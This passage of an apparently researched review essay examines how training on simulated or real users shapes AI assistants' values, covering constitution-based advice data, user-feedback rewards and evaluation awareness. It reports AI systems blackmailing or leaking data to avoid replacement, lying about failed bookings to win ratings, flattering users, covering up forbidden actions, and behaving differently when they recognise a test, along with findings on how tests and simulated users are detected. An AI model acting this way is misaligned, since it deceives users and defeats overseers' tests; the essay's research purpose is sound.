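The advice conversations in the lower half of the table look much less like the tests. The user faces the dilemma instead of the assistant, which has no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Yet training on 3 million tokens of this advice had as much effect as training on about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas.

To produce the conversations, Kutasov and colleagues first divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, into short sections. They used these sections to generate situations in which a user needs help with something difficult and fairly serious, such as arbitrating a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Claude drafted the user's message, then reviewed and improved it. Claude then answered the message, with an instruction that encouraged replies in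 line with the constitution. Finally, Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section as well as possible.

The researchers left out individual steps to see which ones mattered. When they skipped revising the user's message, misbehaviour was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method's result. When they skipped the final rewrite of the reply, it was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so the advice format alone did little to reduce misbehaviour.

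The model trained on advice also had the best overall score on an automated audit broader than the three tests, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of test-like dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had a blackmail rate near zero after training on test-like dilemmas. But in situations far from its training data, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas.

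A language model wrote the users' messages here, so invented users can evidently help to teach values that carry over. But these users only had to make a request. The pipeline stops after the assistant's reply, so no user objects to it or thanks the assistant for a bad one. The user also has no influence on which replies the model learns to produce, because in supervised fine-tuning the developer supplies them. Most of the ways an unrealistic user can distort RL are therefore absent. Kutasov and colleagues say they have used the same prompts in RL, with suitable rewards, and seen similar effects, but they give no figures.

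One of their experiments did use RL throughout. The baseline training conversations covered many subjects, but most consisted of a harmful request with a brief system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation) or none. For the altered version, the researchers kept the users' messages but added descriptions of tools and made the system prompts longer and more varied. The tools were never useful, and a human user was always present. The model improved faster on the dilemmas when the training mixture included some of these altered conversations. The effect was small but statistically significant.

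Either the tools or the system prompts could have produced the improvement, because both changed at the same time. The absence of tools had seemed to be the gap in the first place, but some of the new prompts also made the test of judgement harder by describing circumstances in which the harmful request was supposedly acceptable.

The tests covered a limited set of bad actions in staged scenarios, used older Claude models, and did not measure sycophancy. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its RL tasks rewarded cheating. The problems in MacDiarmid's experiment began with such rewards, and rewards from easily satisfied simulated users could have a similar effect.

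### Teaching values before the examples

If reasons matter, a developer could teach them before showing the model how to behave. This can be done in midtraining, a stage between the initial training on text and the later training as an assistant, by training the model on documents about its intended values. Li and colleagues, who ran the cheese experiment, also tested this method on a more serious problem.

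The models first read documents that discussed a specification of good conduct, including why fear of being shut down distorts judgement. They were then fine-tuned on single-message conversations. In the test, each model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. Misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Fine-tuning on replies that included the model's reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone worked nearly as well as both together, although with a great deal of fine-tuning data that included reasoning, the second model eventually did about as well without the documents.

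Li and colleagues also varied the specification while keeping the amount of training data equal. All versions had the same five core rules. One version explained the values behind the rules, and another of the same length split them into many narrower subrules. Both did better than the rules alone. Explanations were better than subrules at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify doing harm. In the first Qwen model, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. In the second, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with subrules. These results give some support to explaining the reasons for rules, but detailed rules also helped, so they don't settle which approach is better.

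OpenAI found a much smaller effect from midtraining. It made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, training one on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, one on as many documents about AI systems that behave badly, and one on neither set. All three then went through the same RL, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions came out in the expected order. On most of the chat tests, the version that had read about an AI behaving well and the one that had read about an AI behaving badly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version that had read neither. On one broad test of concern for people's wellbeing, the version that had read about bad behaviour did better than the one that had read about good behaviour. Averaged over the agentic tests, the three were indistinguishable. OpenAI suggests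 that reading about alignment at all may have mattered more than whether the AI in the story behaved well.

These documents explained why the AI had avoided the other option, so written reasons are not enough to produce a value that carries over, at least in this amount and with this later training. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about the constitution, together with stories of admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and that the benefits of such documents survived RL. But their RL tasks rewarded harmless behaviour. OpenAI's RL was a harder test of whether an early influence lasts, because it had nothing to do with good conduct.

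The two results also conflict less than the headlines suggest. Both companies tested for blackmail, and both saw an improvement. It was one of the two chat tests on which OpenAI's first two versions clearly differed, and the version that had read about good behaviour did better. OpenAI also tested a wide range of other behaviour and mostly found no improvement.

Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, is more pessimistic than the earlier *Teaching Claude Why*. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an experienced researcher's assessment in a statement of priorities, so it carries less weight than an experiment would. But Lindsey cites real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems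 or tried to cover up forbidden actions. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic has applied their methods to every model released since Claude Opus 4.5, so some of the models involved had presumably received this kind of training.

On the other side, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and in audits that ran over several messages. Of the successes, this one bears most closely on candour in conversation. But existing benchmarks already measure these failures well, and a multi-message audit is still different from a conversation with a user who sincerely believes something false.

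### Realism, variety or stated reasons

Training data that resembles the test is not sufficient. The test-like dilemmas were closest to the blackmail scenario, but training on advice, which was much less similar, worked better with a fraction of the data. This doesn't mean realism is unimportant, because the dilemmas resembled a test rather than the conversations an assistant will have after release. The failures with tools also suggest that leaving out a whole kind of situation does harm. None of the experiments replaced invented users with real ones, so they provide little evidence about whether realistic users matter. The closest comparison left out the step in which Claude improved the users' messages, and this made no clear difference. With only one message per conversation, a more realistic user had little opportunity to affect the results.

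The case for variety is plausible but has less evidence behind it. If some training conversations include tools and others don't, the absence of tools no longer indicates that good behaviour will earn a reward, so the model has less reason to behave well only when tools are absent. A developer could vary the typical features of simulated users in the same way, for example by including both long, courteous objections and short, blunt ones. The direct evidence is one RL experiment that made two changes at once and had a small effect. The mixtures of good and bad data also show that variety can backfire if the bad examples all share a feature, since the model may learn to switch to bad behaviour when that feature is present.

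The evidence is best for stated reasons, because there the researchers came closest to changing one thing at a time. Training on replies that argued from ethical principles brought misbehaviour down to about 3% instead of 15%, with similar dilemmas and the right decision in every example. But the extra instructions also made the replies more cautious and more deferential to human decisions, and the final rewriting of the advice could have improved it in several ways. Li's and OpenAI's results together suggest that explanations work best when the model also sees examples of an assistant acting on them.

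If the assistant only repeats the rule to the user who insists that 1900 was a leap year, the model might learn just to defend facts about calendars. If the assistant also explains that agreeing would leave the user with a false belief he may act on, the model could apply the same lesson to a medical dose or a tax deadline, whoever is asking. In RL, nobody writes that explanation for the assistant. It has to come from what the model learned earlier, or the judge has to reward it, which may produce the kind of display that Stokoe saw in police role-plays.

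Evans expects that training on narrow good behaviour can spread to other good behaviour, much as bad behaviour does. But he tells Qureshi that the two differ in practice, because almost any bad disposition counts as a failure, while a company wants one very specific kind of good behaviour nearly every time. If a billion people use an assistant and it seriously misbehaves towards one in a thousand of them, that affects a million people. An assistant whose values carry over to most conversations may therefore still misbehave towards a great many users. The 1% in Anthropic's table can't be compared directly with the one-in-a-thousand rate, because those scenarios were built to provoke misbehaviour.

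## Would training on real conversations produce better values?

Real users bring their own purposes, mistakes and moods to a conversation, so training on what they write would avoid many of the faults of simulated users. It is less clear whether this would also give an assistant better values, because the experiments that favour real conversations measure the quality of replies, which is not direct evidence about values. The evidence on values comes mainly from a released model that became sycophantic, an experiment with simulated users, and a study of how people rated their own conversations.

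### Learning from what users write next

Users who are unhappy with a reply often explain what is wrong with it. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, turned these explanations into training data, a method they call RL from Human Interaction. They had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, 26.5% returned to an earlier request with feedback, such as asking for more detail, and 1.25% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth exchange, 83% of user messages were requests with feedback.

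When a user gives feedback on an unsatisfactory reply, the assistant uses it to rewrite the reply. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), an algorithm that learns from pairs of better and worse replies, then makes the assistant more likely to produce the rewrite and less likely to produce the original. For requests without feedback, a language model first uses the user's past conversations to write a short description of their preferences, such as a liking for statistics. The assistant then writes 64 replies, a reward model scores them using this description, and the best and worst become the training pair.

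Jin and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A judge that imitated individual WildChat users preferred the model's replies to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time before this training, and 52.0% after the model was trained on rewrites. Ten participants also each compared replies at 50 points. They chose the model trained on rewrites over the starting model 72.6% of the time, and the one trained with user descriptions over the starting model 74.0% of the time.

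The users' feedback accounts for only part of this. When the model wrote new replies without seeing the old reply or the user's objection, training on them still raised the judge's figure to 46.3%, achieving about 70% of the full improvement. Filtering mattered more. The researchers discarded any rewrite that the reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality pairs, and they report gains of about 3 points without this step, instead of about 20. So even with real conversations, a separate model's scores determined which of the users' wishes the assistant learned from. The feedback may also not always fit the replies, because the researchers had replaced ChatGPT's replies with Llama's but kept the users' messages.

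They found no public collection of real conversations about difficult reasoning, so for reasoning they simulated users who pointed out which step of a solution was wrong. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. These simulated users objected only to steps that human annotators had marked as mistakes. Unlike real users' pushback, theirs was therefore a perfect cue in Brunswik's terms.

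Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model. They show the model the user's next message, with an instruction to let it guide the answer, and measure how this changes the probability of each word in the reply:

advantage of word i = ln( P(word i | conversation, next message) / P(word i | conversation) )

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains. With the complaint in its context, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so their advantage is negative and training discourages them. After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, all four models tested did better on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general helpfulness. One model improved from 37.9% to 46.1%, though it got slightly worse on hard math and coding problems.

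The leap-year example shows a risk in this method that the researchers didn't test. Suppose the model gives the correct answer about 1900 with probability 0.9, but with probability only 0.3 given the user's later objection. The advantage of the correct answer is ln(0.3/0.9), or about −1.1, so training makes that answer less likely. If the probability stays close to 0.9 despite the objection, training changes almost nothing. The method could therefore train a model that already yields to objections to yield in its first reply, before anyone has objected. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the user's own hidden reward. Maximising that reward is a good aim only to the extent that users know the facts and want what is good for them.

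### Silent users and mistaken ones

Most users don't comment on the reply they have just received. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% gave no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers then trained reward models on about 186,000 replies, labelled by how the user responded.

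The larger of these reward models scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a wrong one with a more attractive style. The best of eight conventional reward models, trained on people's choices between replies, scored 62.8%. But the larger model did worse than seven of the eight on another benchmark, RewardBench. The RM-Bench result is encouraging for candour because it suggests that real users' objections, taken together, contain information about what is true as well as what people like.

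But some users objected when the assistant had rightly refused a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for such cases and corrected about 572 labels, roughly 0.3% of the data. Without these corrections, the smaller reward model preferred a justified refusal in only 28.5% of test cases, compared with 90.4% with them. It also favoured helpful answers to harmless requests more often, in 97.0% of cases rather than 72.0%, so the uncorrected data had trained it to score refusals lower in general. A few hundred labels probably had such a large effect because almost nobody thanks an assistant for refusing, so little in the data favours refusals.

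The correction covered only refusals, so if a user insists that 1900 was a leap year, the objection would presumably still count as evidence against the right answer. On common questions, other users' justified objections may outweigh mistaken ones like this, but not when most people share the same mistake.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, including an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

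The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' response. No test required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April. By 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

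The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on approval. If training teaches a model to win approval by flattery, the flattery will look like an improvement in a trial that measures approval. OpenAI said in its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give far more weight to long-term satisfaction.

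The episode is direct evidence that a released assistant's values got worse after training that included real users' ratings. It is weaker evidence that the ratings caused the change, because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment.

An experiment at Meta better isolates the effect of such a reward, although it did not measure sycophancy. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users gave to about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, and released each to some of the chatbot's users.

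| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The assistant learned to say goodbye, and in one example it answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts became more cheerful in tone and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without this training.

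The heart predictor was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it penalised some justified refusals. Han and colleagues used separate rewards for helpfulness and safety to counteract these problems. OpenAI's primary reward had played much the same role before the GPT-4o update weakened it.

### What approval can teach

Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training on user feedback could have much worse effects. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies, and training repeatedly reinforced the highest-rated replies.

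In one setting, the assistant tried to book something, such as a flight, but the tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, users wanted encouragement to take drugs, steal or be violent, and the assistant learned to give it. When users asked political questions, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

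Not everyone rewards bad advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy-like conversations with sensible users in the majority. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. Feedback from the other 98% did not prevent this, because the assistant could tell the two groups apart by what they wrote and win approval from both. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13% chance (0.98^100) of seeing no susceptible user. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, this assistant scored the same as before training.

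Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy-like conversations but improved scores on standard tests. Having a judge remove harmful conversations before training usually helped more. But in the booking task, the assistant stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

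The researchers designed these simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what such feedback can teach but not how common it is. Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic, but they argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users give this kind of feedback. A trial with real users would have been expensive and, in these settings, hard to justify ethically.

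The booking result depends least on gullible users, because anyone who can't see what the assistant did might thank it for a failure. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) found the same weakness in small models that learned each night from the day's work, again with simulated customers. A separate model read each customer's reaction and selected the attempts that seemed to have pleased them. On customer-service tasks, the customers saw the conversation but not the company's database, and real customers in the same position would know no more. The model read the simulated customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant.

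### How people rate conversations that may harm them

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Anthropic's data to study disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't their own, or act in ways they don't stand by. Language models classified 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of them, most often because Claude validated what the user already believed, including, in some cases, elaborate stories of persecution. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

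The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and this was true for each of the three kinds of harm. The share was also above average when the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. But it was well below average when the user had acted on Claude's words or adopted its moral judgement in a way that didn't reflect their own values. These users often expressed regret, as when people sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote that it "wasn't me". Users therefore seem to give harmful conversations lower ratings mainly when they have noticed the harm.

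This evidence is observational, and no one trained a model on the ratings for the study. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and there is no record of how the same person would have rated a more candid reply. People who seek validation may also give higher ratings whatever reply they receive.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit replies that take over a user's judgement, sampled 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. Selecting the highest-scoring reply from a larger number of samples changed the rate of disempowering replies little. The preference model therefore lacked the bias towards such replies that raw ratings suggest, but it also gave an assistant no clear incentive to avoid them.

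### Where conversations come from and who scores them

The source of the conversations and the source of the reward are separate choices. A developer can train on real conversations without rewarding the assistant for pleasing the people in them, and can also reward an assistant for pleasing simulated users.

| Conversations | Reward based on the user's approval | Reward from another source |
|---|---|---|
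| Simulated | Williams and colleagues: simulated users rate the assistant | Suh and colleagues: two judges score talks with a simulator |
| Real | Han and colleagues: a model predicts users' heart reactions | Jin and colleagues: in one comparison, a general reward model scores new replies to real requests |

Many systems fall between these cases. In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), Meta trained the characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The prompts came from real traffic, but the main reward came from trained annotators' choices between replies. Meta gave users' own reactions a smaller role because it found them noisy. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) combines a reward for purchases with instructions that real customers gave during the conversation. A purchase is easier to verify than satisfaction, although an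 agent can talk a customer into buying the wrong thing.

Nie and colleagues also provide evidence that the source of the conversations matters. When they trained the same model on prompts from the latest version's traffic rather than from earlier versions' traffic, a measure of active users' engagement was 10.6% higher. Old logs therefore lose some of their value as an assistant changes, which is a reason for caution about WildChat.

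But a separate scorer doesn't guarantee good values. The annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, so the training rewarded engagement even though most of the reward didn't come from users. A reward model trained on user traffic scored one version above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but real users' engagement by the same measure fell by 2.9%. That version had also begun to overuse emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model is exploiting the reward model's errors.

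The failures with GPT-4o and in Williams's experiment both involved rewarding approval, from real users in the first case and simulated users in the second. Replacing simulated conversations with real ones would not by itself have prevented either failure. As in the earlier reward calculation, the scorer determines whether an assistant learns to hold firm or yield when it practises with mistaken objections. Real conversations combined with a judge that checks the facts are the most promising option for training candour, though no known study has compared this combination with the same judge and simulated users.

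### Whose conversations a developer may use

Many people who chat with an assistant wouldn't want their messages used for training, and those who allow it may differ from those who don't. Suppose 10% of users are in distress, and 10% of them agree to share their conversations, compared with 50% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, the developer would get data from 10 people in distress and 450 others, so people in distress would be about 2% of the people in the training data. These figures are invented, but a gap like this would remove some of the users whom simulators also fail to represent.

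Samples of real conversations may also leave out business customers. In 2026 Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR study Claude conversations through a privacy-preserving tool, but the samples included only people on consumer plans. For Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic used only conversations from people who had agreed to let it use their data to improve its models. These samples were for research rather than training, but they show how much a sample of real conversations can differ from overall use. Anthropic says that public collections of conversations lean towards casual use and may not reflect how most people use AI.

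Rewards based on ratings narrow the group further. The hearts in Han's study tended to come from conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time and rated ones for longer, so a developer who wants to look back over a year may have to rely on people who chose to rate. Jin and colleagues kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback. Variety still helps within such a group. With the same amount of data, Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from 10, and Peng and colleagues also found that more users made a better reward model.

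Consent from the user doesn't settle every privacy question. Someone who asks for help with a divorce may paste in messages from a spouse who never consented. Meta's team ran automatic checks to remove identifying information before annotators or models saw the conversations. If these checks discard whole conversations, they probably discard more of the personal ones, where flattery and bad advice can do the most harm. Methods like Jin's, which build a description of each user from past conversations, also need more of a person's history than methods that use one exchange at a time.

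### Effects that arrive late

The most important information about a reply may not exist yet when a developer trains on it. Advice to leave a job can seem excellent that evening and prove to be a mistake six months later. Meta released eight versions of its social model between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. At that pace, a developer would have replaced the model that gave the advice several times before the mistake became clear. The developer would also have to work out which of many conversations had influenced the decision. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who regret following an assistant's advice may never come back to say so.

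Developers therefore use something they can measure sooner. *SAGE* (2026) describes how the makers of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, revise its prompt to increase the share of people who return the next day. They chose this measure over changes in scores on a standard depression questionnaire because software records it automatically, while questionnaires burden users and many people stop filling them in. In defense of the choice, they note that people who use Ash more also tend to improve more on the questionnaire. But people who are recovering may find it easier to keep using the app, and people who have become dependent on a chatbot also return the next day.

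Longer-term measures are harder to use as rewards. Han and colleagues predicted changes in heart reactions across ten versions of their model with a correlation of 0.95, but they warn that signals such as whether people keep using the product are much harder to predict from a reply. Simulated users don't solve this problem, since nothing happens to them after the conversation ends. Developers could ask real users months later how things turned out, but they would hear only from those who still wanted to answer.

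## Can a model tell an artificial conversation from a real one?

If an assistant can tell simulated users from real ones, training may improve its behaviour only with the simulated ones, much as MacDiarmid's models still misbehaved when using tools after safety training in chat. The experiment with Alice and Bob suggested that this can happen without any plan to deceive.

Suppose an assistant's tendency to keep a correct answer after pushback depends on two adjustable numbers, a and b, while k measures how strongly the assistant registers that a user is simulated:

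log-odds of holding with a simulated user = a + k·b

log-odds of holding with a real user = a

Each training step changes a number in proportion to its effect on the outcome, so training with simulated users changes b by k times as much as a. Only 1/(1 + k²) of the improvement carries over to real users. If a and b start at 0, the assistant initially holds firm 50% of the time with both kinds of user. If training raises the log-odds with simulated users to 4, it holds firm with them 98% of the time. With real users, the figure is 98% if k is 0, 88% if k is 1, and 60% if k is 3. These figures are invented, and a language model has billions of adjustable numbers, but the example shows that it matters how strongly a model registers the difference, as well as whether it could detect it.

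*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* argues that a chat model whose internal activity distinguishes real users from simulated ones may learn to do better only with the simulated ones. The paper reports no experiment on this.

### Recognising a test and mentioning it

Most of the evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) compared real ChatGPT conversations, replays of real conversations and conventional tests. GPT-5.2 wrote the assistant's replies in all three.

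To measure the ability to recognise a test, the researchers gave each full transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from real use or a test. A monitor searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Another monitor searched for reasoning about graders or oversight, which the researchers call metagaming.

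| Conversations | Detector answers "test" | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about graders or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
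| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (technical questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The zeros are unsurprising, because the last four tests measure ability rather than alignment. The other figures show that the measurements can differ widely on the same test. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every AIME transcript as a test when asked, but it rarely reasoned about graders while solving the problems. In the reward-hacking tests, it often reasoned about graders but seldom mentioned an alignment test.

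Obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py, made most tests easy to identify. The detector also mistook some real conversations for tests, mostly when people were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

Replayed conversations looked about as natural as real ones, which is expected because real people wrote all the user messages. But the detector only had to choose between real use and a test. It was not given a replay alongside its original and asked to pick out the replay, so the similar percentages don't prove that it couldn't.

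The detector also read each transcript in a fresh context, after the conversation ended. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking afterwards doesn't reveal whether a model recognised the test while it was answering. Relying on the model's own statements can instead miss cases where it recognised a test without mentioning it.

Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from expressing awareness of a test. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, reports a similar pattern without such steering. On hazardous tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where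 its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The two groups of episodes may also have differed in other ways. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test, but then carried out the instruction.

### Making artificial conversations more realistic

Many safety tests are now audits, in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and writes both the user's messages and any tool results. An audit resembles training with a simulated user more closely than a mathematics exam does. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make audits harder to recognise.

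Ahlqvist and colleagues' main measure is the realism win rate. A copy of the model under test reads two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and decides which is more realistic. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it chooses the audit, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart. They consider this measure closer to an upper bound on evaluation awareness, and they consider a model's unprompted remarks about being tested to be a lower bound.

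Ordinary audits had a win rate of only 14% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% with GPT-5.5. Differences in subject matter probably explain some of this, because the real transcripts were everyday WildChat conversations while the audits often involved dramatic temptations.

The researchers first tried having the auditor revise each message or tool result before sending it. A copy of the tested model criticised the draft, the auditor rewrote it, and the copy chose the version that looked more like real use. With four drafts at each step and two rounds of criticism for each, the win rates rose to 23%, 26%, 7% and 6%. Using a similar amount of computing for longer audits with several branches helped less. On a subset of the tests with Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch won 18% of the time, compared with 28% for the revised audits.

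The other remedy, used for programming, was to run the tested model inside the software it would normally work in, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tool descriptions were genuine. This raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21% and GPT-5.5's from 0.1% to 3%. The gains for the other three models were not statistically significant. Combining the two remedies gave the best result for every model.

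A real opening message was far from enough to make an audit pass as a real conversation. Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits from the first messages of 50 real programming sessions and compared each audit with its original. Neither remedy alone reached 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Suh and colleagues also gave some of their simulators real openings, and the rest of those conversations may have been just as recognisable. In the programming audits, though, the model could have recognised the simulated tool results as easily as the simulated user's messages.

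Both Claude models also behaved differently in the more realistic audits, where they tended to validate a sympathetic user who pushed back once instead of keeping to their assessment. This is one of the few findings here that directly concerns candour. However, the revision also made the audits longer, more gradual and less blunt, and any of these changes could have made the models more sycophantic even if they recognised both kinds of audit equally well. The finding therefore doesn't establish that the models had been candid only because they recognised the earlier audits as tests.

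In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) kept more of the real conversation. They cut real programming sessions partway through and had an auditor continue each for up to three exchanges, writing the user's messages and the tool results. A judge then compared the result with 30 other real sessions. The original sessions won 43% of these comparisons, so the standard to match is 43% rather than 50%. The continued sessions won 42%, and audits invented from scratch won 29%.

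In 5 of the 900 continued sessions, the model seemed unsure whether it was being tested, but it never said outright that it was. The comparison of realism is based on only ten original sessions, and the judge saw the genuine opening along with the continuation. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was a fairly small model separate from the tested ones, and it had also written the continuations. The tested models might have noticed more than the judge did, which may also be why invented audits did so much better here than in Ahlqvist's study.

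Real context also helped at OpenAI, where Williams and colleagues simulated the tools in real programming sessions. They showed a GPT-5.4 model a real ending and a simulated one and asked it which was real. The model chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls, and read-only versions of network services. The researchers had also tuned the simulator's instructions against this model, so a different model might be better at spotting the simulated endings.

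### Recognising a simulated user

None of these studies tests whether a model can detect a simulated user separately from other artificial cues. AIME presents a mathematics problem and has no simulated user. OpenAI's replays contain only real user messages, and in audits the model may be detecting an artificial scenario or artificial tools. The 99% detection rates therefore don't show how often models detect simulated users.

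Simulated users are nevertheless easy to recognise from what they write, as Meshi and colleagues found with Google's shoppers. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* trained a simple classifier on 19 features of users' messages in customer-service tasks, such as their length and politeness. It separated people from standard simulators with 92% to 99% accuracy. For one simulator in the shop tasks, the most useful feature was the share of very short messages. Human readers were much worse at telling them apart. Sixteen annotators judged the standard simulator human 46.5% of the time, so a program may still easily detect a simulator that readers often mistake for a person.

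Language models can also detect the differences. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) had GPT-5 reconstruct the last user message in 998 WildChat conversations. A judge model then scored how typical of a user each message was. The real messages averaged 4.07 and GPT-5's averaged 2.94. They differed most in how users paced the information they gave. In *TRACER* (2026), when annotators judged general-purpose simulators non-human, a very common reason was the lack of typing errors, fillers and unfinished sentences.

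Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, come closest to measuring what a model detects about a conversation without being prompted. They took seven collections of conversations, hid the assistant's replies, and recorded the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B as it processed the users' messages. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to this activity, identified the source of 53% of the conversations, compared with 14% by chance. It did best on chats with paid crowd workers, identifying 86% of them.

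These differences go well beyond subject matter. When Suh and Chang matched pairs of collections on topic, type of request, length and other features, accuracy at telling them apart fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points. Simulators trained on different collections also inherited their differences. A probe trained only on real conversations identified which of two collections a simulator had learned from with 59% to 75% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Even a trained simulator may therefore be recognisable, if only because its users resemble those in one old collection more than the people who use the assistant today.

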